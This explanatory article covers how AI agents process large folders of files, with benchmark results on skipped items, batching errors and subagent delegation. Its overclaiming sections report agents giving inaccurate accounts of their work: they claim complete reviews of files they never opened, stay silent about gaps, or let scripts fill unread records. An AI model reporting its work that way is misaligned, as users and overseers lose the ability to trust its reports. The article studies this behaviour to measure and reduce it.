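# How reliably AI agents process many files: skipped items, leakage between records, and checking by two independent models

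## How an agent works through a folder of files

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a program. People now give agents whole folders of invoices, contracts, scientific papers or source code and ask for the same operation on every file. An item is a file, row or record that should yield one result. Good and bad work are hard to tell apart without opening the files, which people delegate the job to avoid. For example, a spreadsheet with 988 rows looks much like one with 1,000.

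A company might have 1,000 supplier invoices, each a one-page PDF in the same folder. The accounts department wants six fields from each: supplier, invoice number, date, net amount, tax and total. A correct result is a table with 1,000 rows and 6,000 values.

### How the text of an invoice reaches the model

A language model takes in text as tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word, and produces more tokens in reply. It cannot open files itself, so it produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format such as "read invoice-0001.pdf". The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies with a message that contains no tool call. Bolin describes the loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) for OpenAI's harness, Codex. Anthropic's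 counterpart is Claude Code.

An invoice on disk has no effect on the model until its text enters the prompt. The basic loop also doesn't count how many of the 1,000 invoices the agent has processed. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, only the agent decides whether the work is finished, unless the user supplies a check that it can run.

The prompt must fit in the context window, which is the number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, including both input and output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for all four of the company's current models, with at most 128,000 tokens of output. A PDF page typically uses 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, plus more for the page image, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*. The 1,000 invoices therefore need 1.5 to 3 million tokens before images, which is too much for one window.

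When a long session approaches the limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the conversation so far with a shorter version. Claude Code clears older tool outputs first and then summarises the rest. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. In the invoice job, the agent could lose the instruction to enter credit notes as negative amounts.

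Tools also limit how much the model sees at once. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, a search for file names in Claude Code returns at most 100 files and flags when there are more. The model receives the full output of a successful command only up to about 30,000 characters. Beyond that, it gets a short preview and the path of a file that holds the rest. At roughly four characters per token, 30,000 characters is the text of three to five invoices. *Tools reference* also describes a notice on any file too long to read in one go. Other harnesses set different limits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that stops listing files at 500 and truncates lines longer than 2,000 characters. A model can fetch what was cut off only by making another tool call.

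An agent can also start subagents, which are separate model sessions that each handle part of the work. Each has its own context window and returns one text result. The main agent never receives the subagent's tool calls or the files it read, so it cannot tell from the result alone whether a subagent opened 50 invoices or 40. Harnesses differ in how readily they start subagents. Codex did so only when the user explicitly asked, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* as of May 2026.

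### Five ways to organise the job

The simplest arrangement, called batch prompting, puts all the items into one prompt and asks for all the answers in one response. The model gets every invoice in full, alongside all the others. The 1,000 PDFs can't go into a single request, because Anthropic's interface accepts at most 600 pages at a time. They could fit if the company first extracted the text and the invoices were short. At 500 tokens each, they would fill half the context window. However, Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), by two of the company's engineers, warns that quality degrades when a user asks for a sort of 1,000 or more rows in one prompt.

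The agent loops through the invoices in one long session, reading each one and recording its six values before going on to the next. The model receives each invoice in full, along with whatever remains of the earlier ones. The agent has at least 1.5 million tokens to read, so the session has to be compacted at least once. Compaction may lose rows that exist only in the conversation, but not rows the agent has already written to a file. The same two engineers describe two typical failures of long sessions. The agent may declare the job done after partial progress, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, or it may drift further from the original instructions with each lossy summary. The engineers are reporting experience and give no rates, but both failures follow naturally from the way the loop works.

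An agent can avoid reading most of the files by writing a script of search rules. For example, it prints a few invoices, notices that the amount follows the word "Total", and writes a script that extracts whatever follows that word. The script processes all 1,000 files, while the model reads only the sample and the script's output. Searches with standard commands work the same way. They "scan entire files", according to *You don't need long context* (2026), but only the matching excerpts enter the model's context.

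*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on ten large collections of documents, asking them to find every document that met some condition. One task was to find all the statements that contradicted their accompanying passage, among 290,956 pairs. GPT-6.1-Sol, running in Codex, printed 295 of the pairs, wrote rules that looked for negations, numbers, actions and dates, and refined the rules over several rounds. No text from 287,809 of the pairs ever entered its context. It found 2,057 of the contradictions, about three quarters of them in pairs it had never read, but this was only 17.7% of the total. On another collection, GPT-6-Astra filtered claims by the words they shared with the evidence. It missed a claim that had swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers still appeared in the evidence. An invoice rule that looks for "Total" fails in the same way when a supplier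 prints "Amount due" instead. If all 1,000 invoices came from one template, though, a script might get every value right at almost no cost.

When an agent splits a folder among subagents, more of the text reaches a model. The main agent might divide the folder into 20 batches of 50 invoices and give each batch to a subagent. Each subagent's model receives its 50 invoices, and the main agent receives only the rows that the subagents return. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, split the work in 99 of its 100 runs, with a median of 56.5 subagents per run. On the contradiction task, it made 179 batches and found 79.7% of the answers. Each subagent, running the smaller model Haiku 5.5, still had about 1,600 pairs to check, so batches can be large even after a split.

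Splitting the work among subagents also adds a merging step, which can introduce its own errors. On the contradiction task, the subagents returned 5,161 pairs marked "uncertain"; Opus 5.5 inspected 30 of them and then accepted them all. Splitting the work also doesn't guarantee that any agent reads whole documents. For a collection of biomedical papers, Opus 5.5 first applied a keyword screen, then sent its subagents only excerpts from the papers that passed.

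The remaining arrangement is a separate model call for each file. An ordinary program goes down the list of files without losing count, sends each one to a model with the same instructions, and collects the answers. Each call includes one invoice and nothing from any other. The drawback is that no call can use the results of another, so no single call can detect that two files are copies of the same invoice.

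Codex and Claude Code can both run a separate agent for each item, but they handle failures differently. In Codex, a batch tool starts one worker per row of a table. Each worker must report exactly once, and one that exits without reporting appears in the output as failed, according to *CSV Batch Processing with spawn_agents_on_csv* (2026), a third-party guide. In Claude Code, the agent can write a script that runs one subagent per item. A failed subagent leaves an empty entry in the results, and the example script in Anthropic's documentation ends by dropping the empty entries. If a script like that were used unchanged on 1,000 invoices, it could return 997 rows without an error message.

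### What can go wrong with an invoice

Bulk jobs fail in a handful of distinct ways, and they call for different checks:

- An unread file is one whose content never enters any model's context. Invoice 0412 sits beyond the 100th name in a truncated file list, and the agent never opens it. Coverage is the share of items whose content the agent actually read.
- An omission is an item, or a value within it, that should be in the output and is missing. The agent reads invoice 0413 but writes no row for it, or leaves the tax field blank although the invoice states the tax.
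- Corruption turns a value that was right in the source into a wrong one. Invoice 0414 has a total of 1,480.00 and the table has 1,840.00.
- Leakage between records puts content from one item into the output for another. The row for invoice 0415 carries the date of invoice 0414.
- A duplicate or invented item is a row too many. Invoice 0416 appears twice, or the table lists an invoice number that no file contains.

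These errors can hide one another. If the agent omits one invoice and duplicates another, the table still has the expected 1,000 rows. An unread file may not leave a gap either, because the agent may fill in a plausible row for it. In that case, only the log of tool calls shows that the agent never opened the file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found at least one unread file in 67.9% of runs.

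### Counting the errors

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts values or files. Suppose that 1% of the 6,000 values, or 60, are wrong. If errors occur independently, the chance that all six fields of an invoice are right is 0.99^6, or about 94.1%, so about 59 of the 1,000 invoices (5.9%) contain at least one error. With an error rate p per value and k fields per file, the share of files with an error is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the same 1% error rate, 20 fields per file would raise that share to about 18%. To get 99% of the six-field invoices entirely right, the company would need an error rate per value of about 0.17%.

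Errors are rarely independent in practice. A bad scan can make all six fields wrong, and a shift of one row in the table makes every row below it wrong. If the 60 wrong values were all in ten invoices, only 1% of invoices would be affected. Someone who pays invoices cares about the error rate per file, but the rate per value makes a system look better.

Two further measures separate wrong answers from missing ones. Precision is the share of the values the agent returned that are correct. Recall is the share of the values it should have returned that it returned correctly. If the agent returns 5,700 of the 6,000 values and 5,643 of them are right, its precision is 99% and its recall is about 94%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

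The results from *MExAS* show why one needs both. They are averages over all ten collections, with half of each collection in every run:

| Model | Main way of working | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | search rules | 64.9% | 62.8% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | search rules | 65.0% | 69.6% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | split among subagents | 60.9% | 81.9% | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna | fixed program that reads every document | 43.5% | 80.8% | $29 |

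GPT-6-Luna is a much weaker model than the others, but when a program controlled what it read, it came within about a point of the best recall at less than a tenth of the price. (The program made fewer calls than there were documents, so it did not make a separate call for each file.) Its precision was low because its judgement was weaker. The stronger models judged small sets well, and all three had F1 scores of 93% or 94% on samples of 100 documents. Half the documents in those samples were correct answers, against about 5% in the full collections, which makes high precision easier to achieve. This difference does not explain the recall lost on the full collections. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the search-rule agents' lost recall to documents that the rules passed over.

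The invoice job is easier to check for completeness than a search for contradictions, because the company knows it should get 1,000 rows back, while the number of contradictions is unknown. But counting the rows doesn't show whether the 6,000 values in them are right.

In double-keying, a method from human data entry, two parties extract the same data separately, and any differences are settled by going back to the source. People propose it for agents because there is usually no table of correct answers to check the output against, and two models may make different mistakes, which a comparison would expose.

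## Files that agents leave unread, and what they report

If two agents both skip the same invoice, its row is missing from both tables, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. It therefore matters how often agents skip files and whether they tell the user. Smyth and colleagues measured both with a test they call OverclaimBench. An agent overclaims when its final report describes work that its log shows it did not do.

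### Five folders that fit in one context window

OverclaimBench has five folders, each with a realistic request for a one-page brief. Smyth and colleagues planted a few serious defects in each folder, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers and returns them to callers.

| Task | Files | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
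| Security review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Go/no-go call on a software release | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Vetting a set of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

Each of the eight proprietary models has a context window of at least 500,000 tokens, and the largest folder needs about three quarters of that, so lack of room can't explain any file these models left unread. They ran in their vendors' own harnesses, while four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs. The prompts didn't pressure the agents to cut corners, and each agent was asked to say how it had scoped its review.

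A file counts as touched once a tool result shows at least one line that appears in no other file, whether the main agent or a subagent made the call. A search hit is enough, but a file name in a listing is not. The test is deliberately lenient, so an agent that sees only one line of a 200-line file gets credit for the file, and its report is not penalized for the other 199 lines.

For every run that left files untouched, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) read the agent's report and the list of touched and untouched files. It classified each report as falsely claiming a complete review, not mentioning the untouched files, or disclosing them.

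### What the agents skipped and what they told the user

The 67.9% of runs with at least one untouched file amount to 774 runs. In 409 of them the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The agent disclosed the gap in the remaining 152. By model, as shares of all runs:

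| Model | Touched every file | False claim of complete review | Silent about the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 39% | 1% | 13% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 42% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 34% | 22% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 31% | 8% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 0% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 42% | 15% | 10% |
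| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 48% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 44% | 31% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 28% | 46% | 8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 8% | 54% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Some agents claimed to have read far more than they had. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and told the user that it had read the full source. It reported none of the four planted defects, three of which were in files it had never opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported having read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had left 85 of them unopened, and compiling a file doesn't put its text in the model's context. These runs are not typical, because Smyth and colleagues chose the ones with the least coverage from among those whose verdicts were easy to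 see. Agents can also report a gap well. In a run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 listed how many it had read line by line in each subfolder and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The 80.4% figure may overstate the problem, because an agent that plans a sprint may sensibly search the backlog instead of reading all of it, and not every reader would take silence for a claim of completeness. The stricter figure is the 52.8% of incomplete runs in which the agent said something false. Selective reading isn't justified in a bulk job, where every file has to yield a result. But a bulk job also gives the agent a row to fill for each file, which none of the five tasks did, so the rates may not apply to a job like processing a folder of invoices.

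These rates also don't describe ordinary folders. Smyth and colleagues built large, nested folders with defects spread over several files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The count of touched files comes straight from the log, so it doesn't depend on the judge model. When the judge labelled each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, all eight labels matched in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were between a false claim and silence, both of which count as misleading. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its labels could still be wrong.

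### What the unread files cost

Skipping files made agents miss planted defects. For each defect, Smyth and colleagues had registered every line needed to identify it. Agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had reached their context, but only 1.8% of the time when at least one had not.

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times that rate, and agents that disclosed their gaps missed the most, 76.8%. Agents miss more defects because they leave text unread, whether or not they disclose it. The false claim adds a different harm, since the user has no reason to go back and look.

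Runs that touched every file still had a miss rate of 32.4%, for two reasons. Some agents read a defect but left it out of the report, while others touched the file without reading the part that contained the defect. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs read every line that the test could track.

### Requiring subagents

When free to choose, Claude Sonnet 5 gave part of the work to subagents in 61 of its 100 runs, and Opus 5 never did. To test the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks another 1,200 times. They told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work in half of these runs and forbade subagents in the other half.

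| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that touched every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average per run | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All runs with a misleading report | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents improved coverage. With them, Opus 5's incomplete runs fell from 28 to 6 out of 100, and the share of defects it reported rose from 69.7% to 95.7%. Smyth and colleagues stress that delegation did not make the agents more honest, because a larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading. But the agents' incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so a user who required subagents would have received about a third fewer misleading reports.

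It is unclear why the remaining reports got worse. One plausible reason is that the main agent can't see which files its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

The prompt's wording may also matter. Under the ordinary prompt, Opus 5 worked alone and touched every file in 39 of 100 runs. When the prompt forbade subagents and told it to do all the work itself, it still worked alone but touched every file in 72. GPT-5.6-sol's count rose from 41 to 53, while the counts for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 hardly changed. Smyth and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and the two sets of runs were separate, so something other than the wording might explain the differences.

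### Collections too large to read at once

Most of the folders in OverclaimBench are small enough for an agent to print every file. The collections in *MExAS* run from 4,676 to 290,956 documents, and Zhang and colleagues tested agents with newer models on them. On one collection, the two GPT agents in Codex used their search rules and Claude Opus 5.5 used its subagents to work on the same problem. The collection holds 6,109 programs submitted to programming contests, each with its problem statement. Each agent had to find the 305 programs that the contests' automatic judges had rejected, without seeing the judges' tests.

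GPT-6.1-Sol proceeded in three steps:

1. It wrote a script that ran every program on the sample inputs printed in the problem statement. Of the programs, 4,091 passed, 835 needed review, and 1,183 had no samples to run.
2. It reviewed failures and searched for suspicious patterns, such as very deep recursion or names that the program never defines.
3. It returned 97 programs and marked all the others as accepted.

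The first step is the weak point. The agent's recall was 22%. Of the 305 rejected programs, 221 pass every sample and fail only on the hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of those. It had noted near the start that the samples might not reveal every bug, but its final script still gave 0.94 confidence that any unflagged program that passed the samples would be accepted, whether or not the model had looked at it.

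GPT-6-Astra filled gaps in a similar way when it had to find the refuted statements among 25,252 factual claims. The task required an evidence record for every claim. The published excerpts of its log show that 2,467 claims were reviewed. A script then labelled claims without a verdict as not refuted and calculated each one's confidence from the words it shared with the evidence. The resulting file has all 25,252 records, but in most of them the judgement came from the script rather than a model.

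Opus 5.5 also began by running the contest programs on the sample inputs. It then assigned all 6,109 programs to subagents in 104 batches. It warned them that passing the samples was no evidence of correctness, listed common bugs, and told them to test doubtful programs on random inputs. The subagents found 214 of the 221 programs that only the hidden tests had caught, and recall reached 96%. On half-size versions of this collection, Opus 5.5 cost an average of $111 per run, and GPT-6.1-Sol cost less than $7. Opus 5.5 also returned 207 programs that the judges had accepted.

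Dividing the work among subagents can cause its own failures. In one case, Opus 5.5 had 20 subagents check 2,338 clinical notes for medical errors. According to the answer key, 90 of the notes contained one. Opus 5.5 told the subagents that perhaps half did, and they flagged 241. It then shuffled the notes and gave them to 20 new subagents, this time saying that the error rate was unknown. They flagged 195, including 174 from the first list. Opus 5.5 settled the disagreements itself and rechecked some of the notes that both passes had flagged, but kept most of those. Its final list of 172 notes contained 87 of the 90 errors and 85 false alarms, 71 of which both passes had flagged. Both passes used the same smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and running it twice removed few of its mistakes.

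Some of those false positives may be real errors missing from the answer key. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, review 1,000 false positives from all the tasks, and it attributed 58.5% of them to the answer keys. For Opus 5.5's false positives on the clinical notes, the share was 33%. The agents' precision is therefore probably better than reported.

A subagent can also miss an answer because the main agent never sends it the relevant text. In one run, Opus 5.5 gave its subagents excerpts from biomedical papers, each containing the title, a shortened abstract and up to seven sentences that matched a keyword. One paper on a patient with COVID-19 had 18 sentences about a low platelet count. The first seven linked it to the infection, and a later passage raised the possibility that a drug had caused it. The subagent was allowed to open the full paper but did not. It scored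 the paper 0.15, below Opus 5.5's cutoff of 0.4, so the paper was excluded. Of the 232 answers missed in that run, 196 had passed the keyword screen but scored below the cutoff.

### Recall as the collection grows

Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of each collection from a tenth of the documents to all of them, running each agent three times at each size. As the collections grew, GPT-6.1-Sol's average recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% and GPT-6-Astra's from 84.3% to 53.1%, while Opus 5.5's fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%. Precision changed little for any of them.

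The agents that searched with rules did not read more when the collection was larger. On the task of finding contradicted statements, GPT-6.1-Sol read most of the text of 4,510 pairs when it had a quarter of the collection, but of only 1,338 when it had all of it. As in OverclaimBench, the main limit was how much the agents read. When most of a correct document's text reached a model, the agent returned that document 91% of the time.

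Opus 5.5 also left text unread at some collection sizes. In a test on a tenth of a collection of court decisions, its subagents saw most of the text of every document, but on the full collection they saw most of the text of only 26% of the documents.

The program that made GPT-6-Luna read every document avoids this problem because no model decides when to stop. It sent them in batches of up to 20 documents and 60,000 tokens, and made 12,687 calls to cover half of each collection. It used about 1.6 tokens for every token in the documents, compared with 2.6 for Opus 5.5 and less than 0.1 for the two Codex agents. Zhang and colleagues expect the program's recall to hold at any size, which seems reasonable, but they ran it only once and at one size. They also propose using a stronger model to remove false positives from its answers, but they don't report testing this.

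The two Codex agents rarely warned the user that their results might be incomplete. On the half-size collections, GPT-6.1-Sol gave this warning in its final message in 6 of 100 runs, and GPT-6-Astra did so in 10. Most of these warnings came on the largest collection. In one, the agent said it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. Opus 5.5 warned that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned some limitation of its method in 27 others.

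This partly matches the earlier models' results. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models disclosed that they had left files unread in 14 of 219 incomplete runs, and the three Claude models did so in 51 of 189. The measures differ, though. Saying that answers may be missing is easier than saying which files were not opened, so Opus 5.5's 72% doesn't show that it would pass the stricter test.

### Why agents skip files and say they read them

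An agent may skip files to save effort. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested something close to this with older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The agents were told to open 50 files one at a time, but they also had a tool that could process the files in one batch. In 60 sessions where the instruction was given no extra emphasis, none of the six models complied, although most said they would. In a separate experiment, removing the batch tool raised compliance to 74.7%. Having a convenient shortcut therefore causes part of the problem, at least in these models.

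Models used the batch tool as readily when it gave deceptive results as when it gave honest ones. When the prompt added that the agent must not read in batches, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of sessions, but GPT-4o never did. A single correcting message afterwards corrected the behavior in all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it. These experiments measure whether the agent followed the prescribed method, not how many files it left unread, because an agent that breaks the rule by using a batch tool may still cover every file.

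Saving effort also doesn't fully explain why agents skip steps. In another of Shin's tasks, agents had to find and mask personal data before analysing a text. They had no batch tool to use as a shortcut, but still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions.

Another explanation is that agents are poor at judging when they have done enough. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had 14 models arrange medical care for patients in simulated cases. Each model could take up to 150 actions per case and always saw how many remained. Gemini 3.7 Flash used about 46 steps on average and reached all the required outcomes in only 38.3% of its runs, so many of its failed runs must have ended with actions to spare. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, similarly cites a finding that search agents trained by trial and error answered before they had enough evidence in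 76.5% of the cases examined.

Agents can also stop too late. In experiments with small open models, *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) had agents search a source that kept returning useless results. Agents that knew they were limited to eight actions typically answered at the eighth. With a limit of 16, they answered at the sixteenth, and the extra searches did not improve their performance. When they stopped seems to have depended on the limit and very little on the evidence.

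If agents leave files unread because they lose track of what remains, showing them what remains should help. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, using questions whose answers must satisfy several conditions. Search agents often treated a question as settled while some conditions remained unchecked. They asserted conditions without evidence, overlooked evidence against them, gave up after repeated fruitless searches, or stopped without ever considering one of the conditions. Showing agents a running record of which conditions the evidence supported reduced insufficiently checked answers by up to 26.5% and raised accuracy by up to 11.6%. This is direct evidence that agents lose track, but it comes from questions with a handful of conditions, not folders with hundreds of files.

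None of this explains the false reports very well, since an agent that has stopped early could say so in one sentence. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the false reports come from how developers train these models. After its initial training on text, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees the report but not the log, a report that discloses a gap may score lower than one that claims completeness, and the model would then learn to hide gaps. In a milder version of their explanation, the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports. Training then rewards doing the work and claiming to have done it equally, and the agent makes false claims only later, on tedious tasks.

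Shin's argument shows that when rewards depend on text alone, some of the behaviours with the highest reward serve the user better than others. It doesn't show that training ends up with the worse ones, so it doesn't prove Shin's theorem that such rewards make the gap between promise and action inevitable. Shin's results do fit the idea, since the same models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions when the task called for it, and graders plausibly like written reasons. But Shin did not measure what the graders of these models had rewarded.

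The nearest thing to a test of whether training causes overclaiming comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The rate might have been higher without the change, but there is no version of GPT-5.6 trained the old way for comparison. Smyth and colleagues say that testing the effect of training was beyond the scope of their work. A proper test would train the same model twice, and the grader would check the model's reports against the logs in only one of the runs.

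## Items that go missing or change in the output

An agent can read every invoice in a folder and still return a table with missing or wrong rows. The risk depends on how many items the model handles in one response, how long that response has to be, and how often a model revises the finished table.

### Why people put several items into one prompt

Batch prompting saves money because the model receives the instructions once per batch instead of once per item. Cheng, Kasai and Yu introduced the method in 2023. *BatchGEMBA* (Larionov and Eger, 2025) reports that the method made models up to five times as efficient on arithmetic and common-sense questions, with no loss of accuracy.

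Suppose the instructions for the invoice job take 2,000 tokens and each invoice takes 500. Sending the 1,000 invoices one at a time takes 2.5 million input tokens. Sending them in batches of 20 takes 600,000, because the instructions then add only 100 tokens per invoice.

Caching now offers much of the same saving. Providers charge less for text that stays the same at the start of successive prompts. *Judged in Company* (2026) compares the costs. With S tokens of instructions, L tokens per item and cached tokens at a fraction c of the normal price, a prompt with one item costs cS + L. An uncached batch of k items costs S/k + L per item, so single-item prompts are cheaper whenever c is below 1/k. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, sending the invoices one at a time costs as much as 700,000 ordinary tokens. That is less than uncached batches of five would cost, and only slightly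 more than batches of 20. (These sums leave out the output and the one-off cost of filling the cache.)

### How one missing row spoils the rest

The model writes its answers to a batch as one continuous text, and nothing in that process guarantees one answer per item. It may return 19 answers for 20 invoices. If the answers form a plain list, the program that receives them can match them to the invoices only by position. Here the model skips the second of five invoices:

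| Invoice | Total on the invoice | Total in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0501 | 120.00 | 120.00 | right |
| 0502 | 75.50 | 310.00 | wrong |
| 0503 | 310.00 | 48.20 | wrong |
| 0504 | 48.20 | 990.00 | wrong |
| 0505 | 990.00 | (empty) | missing |

The model read four of the five totals correctly but put only one in the right row. In a batch of n items, skipping the item at position j makes n − j + 1 rows wrong or empty. If every position is equally likely to be skipped, the average number of affected rows is (n + 1)/2, so one omission in a batch of 100 affects about 50 rows on average.

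Counting the answers reveals the gap, unless the model also repeats one.

The usual remedy is to have the model repeat an identifier, such as the file name, with every answer, so that a skipped item affects only its own row. *PromptPack* (2026), which describes a production system for labelling advertisements, matches answers to items by row identifier. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) does the same with batches of 20 scientific studies, partly so that a program can validate the output. Even with identifiers, the model can still put one invoice's content under another's name.

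### What larger batches do to accuracy

Batching does little harm to most models when both the texts and the answers are short. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Each prompt asked one question, for instance whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation. In batches of up to 100, six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000. However, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and the program that collected the labels could not read many of their responses.

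Pipal and colleagues asked for only a list of labels, in the order of the tweets. A skipped tweet would have shifted every later label, so some of the lost accuracy may come from misplaced labels rather than misclassified tweets. They also ran each combination only once, with the tweets in a fixed order.

An invoice needs six answers. Pipal and colleagues also tested asking several questions about each tweet, in batches of 25 tweets. With up to ten questions, seven of the eight models stayed within 2.2 points of their accuracy on one question. With 25 questions, the same seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. A four-question prompt did no worse when background text was added to match the length of the 25-question prompt, so the extra questions caused the loss rather than the extra length.

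Individual rows can also change without affecting accuracy. If batching makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, ten rows have changed but accuracy is the same. *Judged in Company* warns that accuracy on a labelled sample understates the effect of batching for a similar reason.

Results are much worse when each item needs a detailed answer. Larionov and Eger asked models to find and classify the errors in translations, and compared the resulting scores with those of human judges. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing and 0 would be no relationship:

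| Translations per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.340 | 0.384 | 0.269 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.304 |
| Mistral Small | 0.271 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.014 |

When GPT-4o evaluated 16 translations per prompt, its scores bore almost no relation to the human scores, even though bad formatting left only 0.2% of the translations without a usable evaluation. This could happen if the scores shifted by one place, so that each was attached to the wrong translation. Larionov and Eger suggest that the examples interfere with one another, but they don't test either explanation.

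GPT-4o-mini appears far more stable than GPT-4o, but the comparison isn't quite fair. To save money, Larionov and Eger tested GPT-4o only on English–German, where the texts are whole paragraphs, while the other models' results are averages over three language pairs. The longer texts may explain part of GPT-4o's collapse.

Batching can even raise accuracy in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on questions from 13 benchmarks, given singly or in batches of up to 15. Going from single questions to batches of 15 cut the models' average reasoning from 2,950 to 710 tokens per question and raised their average accuracy from 75.0% to 78.2%.

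Part of the gain comes from questions on which a model given one question at a time kept revisiting its answer until it ran out of tokens. Srivastava and colleagues counted these cases as wrong, and batching made them rarer. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's average gain comes from an odd result on one benchmark of scientific tables, where its score rose from 71% to 97% while o1's rose only from 70% to 71%. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so a difference of a few points on any one of them could be chance.

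Event extraction, in which the model pulls the participants in an event out of a text, is the task in this study most like the invoice job. On this task, o1's score for identifying participants fell from 31.8% to 25.2% in batches of five, but rose to 33.9% in batches of 15. Srivastava and colleagues give no specific explanation for the drop.

The apparent disagreement between these experiments partly reflects their different tasks and models. A thousand one-word labels take only a few thousand tokens, and a tweet contains little that a model could overlook. A list of translation errors is longer, and the model has to match each list to the right text. Shorter reasoning helps when a model would otherwise overthink, but it could cause errors on an invoice where the model has to calculate the tax from several lines. Pipal and colleagues found larger differences between models than between batch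 sizes. None of these results transfers directly to invoices, so a company would have to compare batched and single-item answers on a sample of its own invoices.

### Long tables that stop early

A long response can also reach the output limit, which is 128,000 tokens for Anthropic's current models. If each invoice had several line items and needed 200 tokens of output, a single response would reach the limit after 640 of the 1,000 invoices. Models often fail well before that point.

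Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, asked six models to fill in a fixed set of fields from 35 PDF documents. The output had to be valid JSON, a text format for structured data with strict punctuation. Only 107 of the 210 attempts met that condition. How much the model had to write mattered more than how much it had to read:

- Credit agreements averaged 137 pages but needed only about 900 tokens of output. The four models that could open the files got 81% to 87% of the fields right.
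- Research papers averaged 42 pages, but their reference lists brought the output to about 25,000 tokens. Across the six models, 21% of the fields were right.
- Company financial filings averaged 60 pages and had 369 fields to fill. None of the 42 attempts produced valid output.

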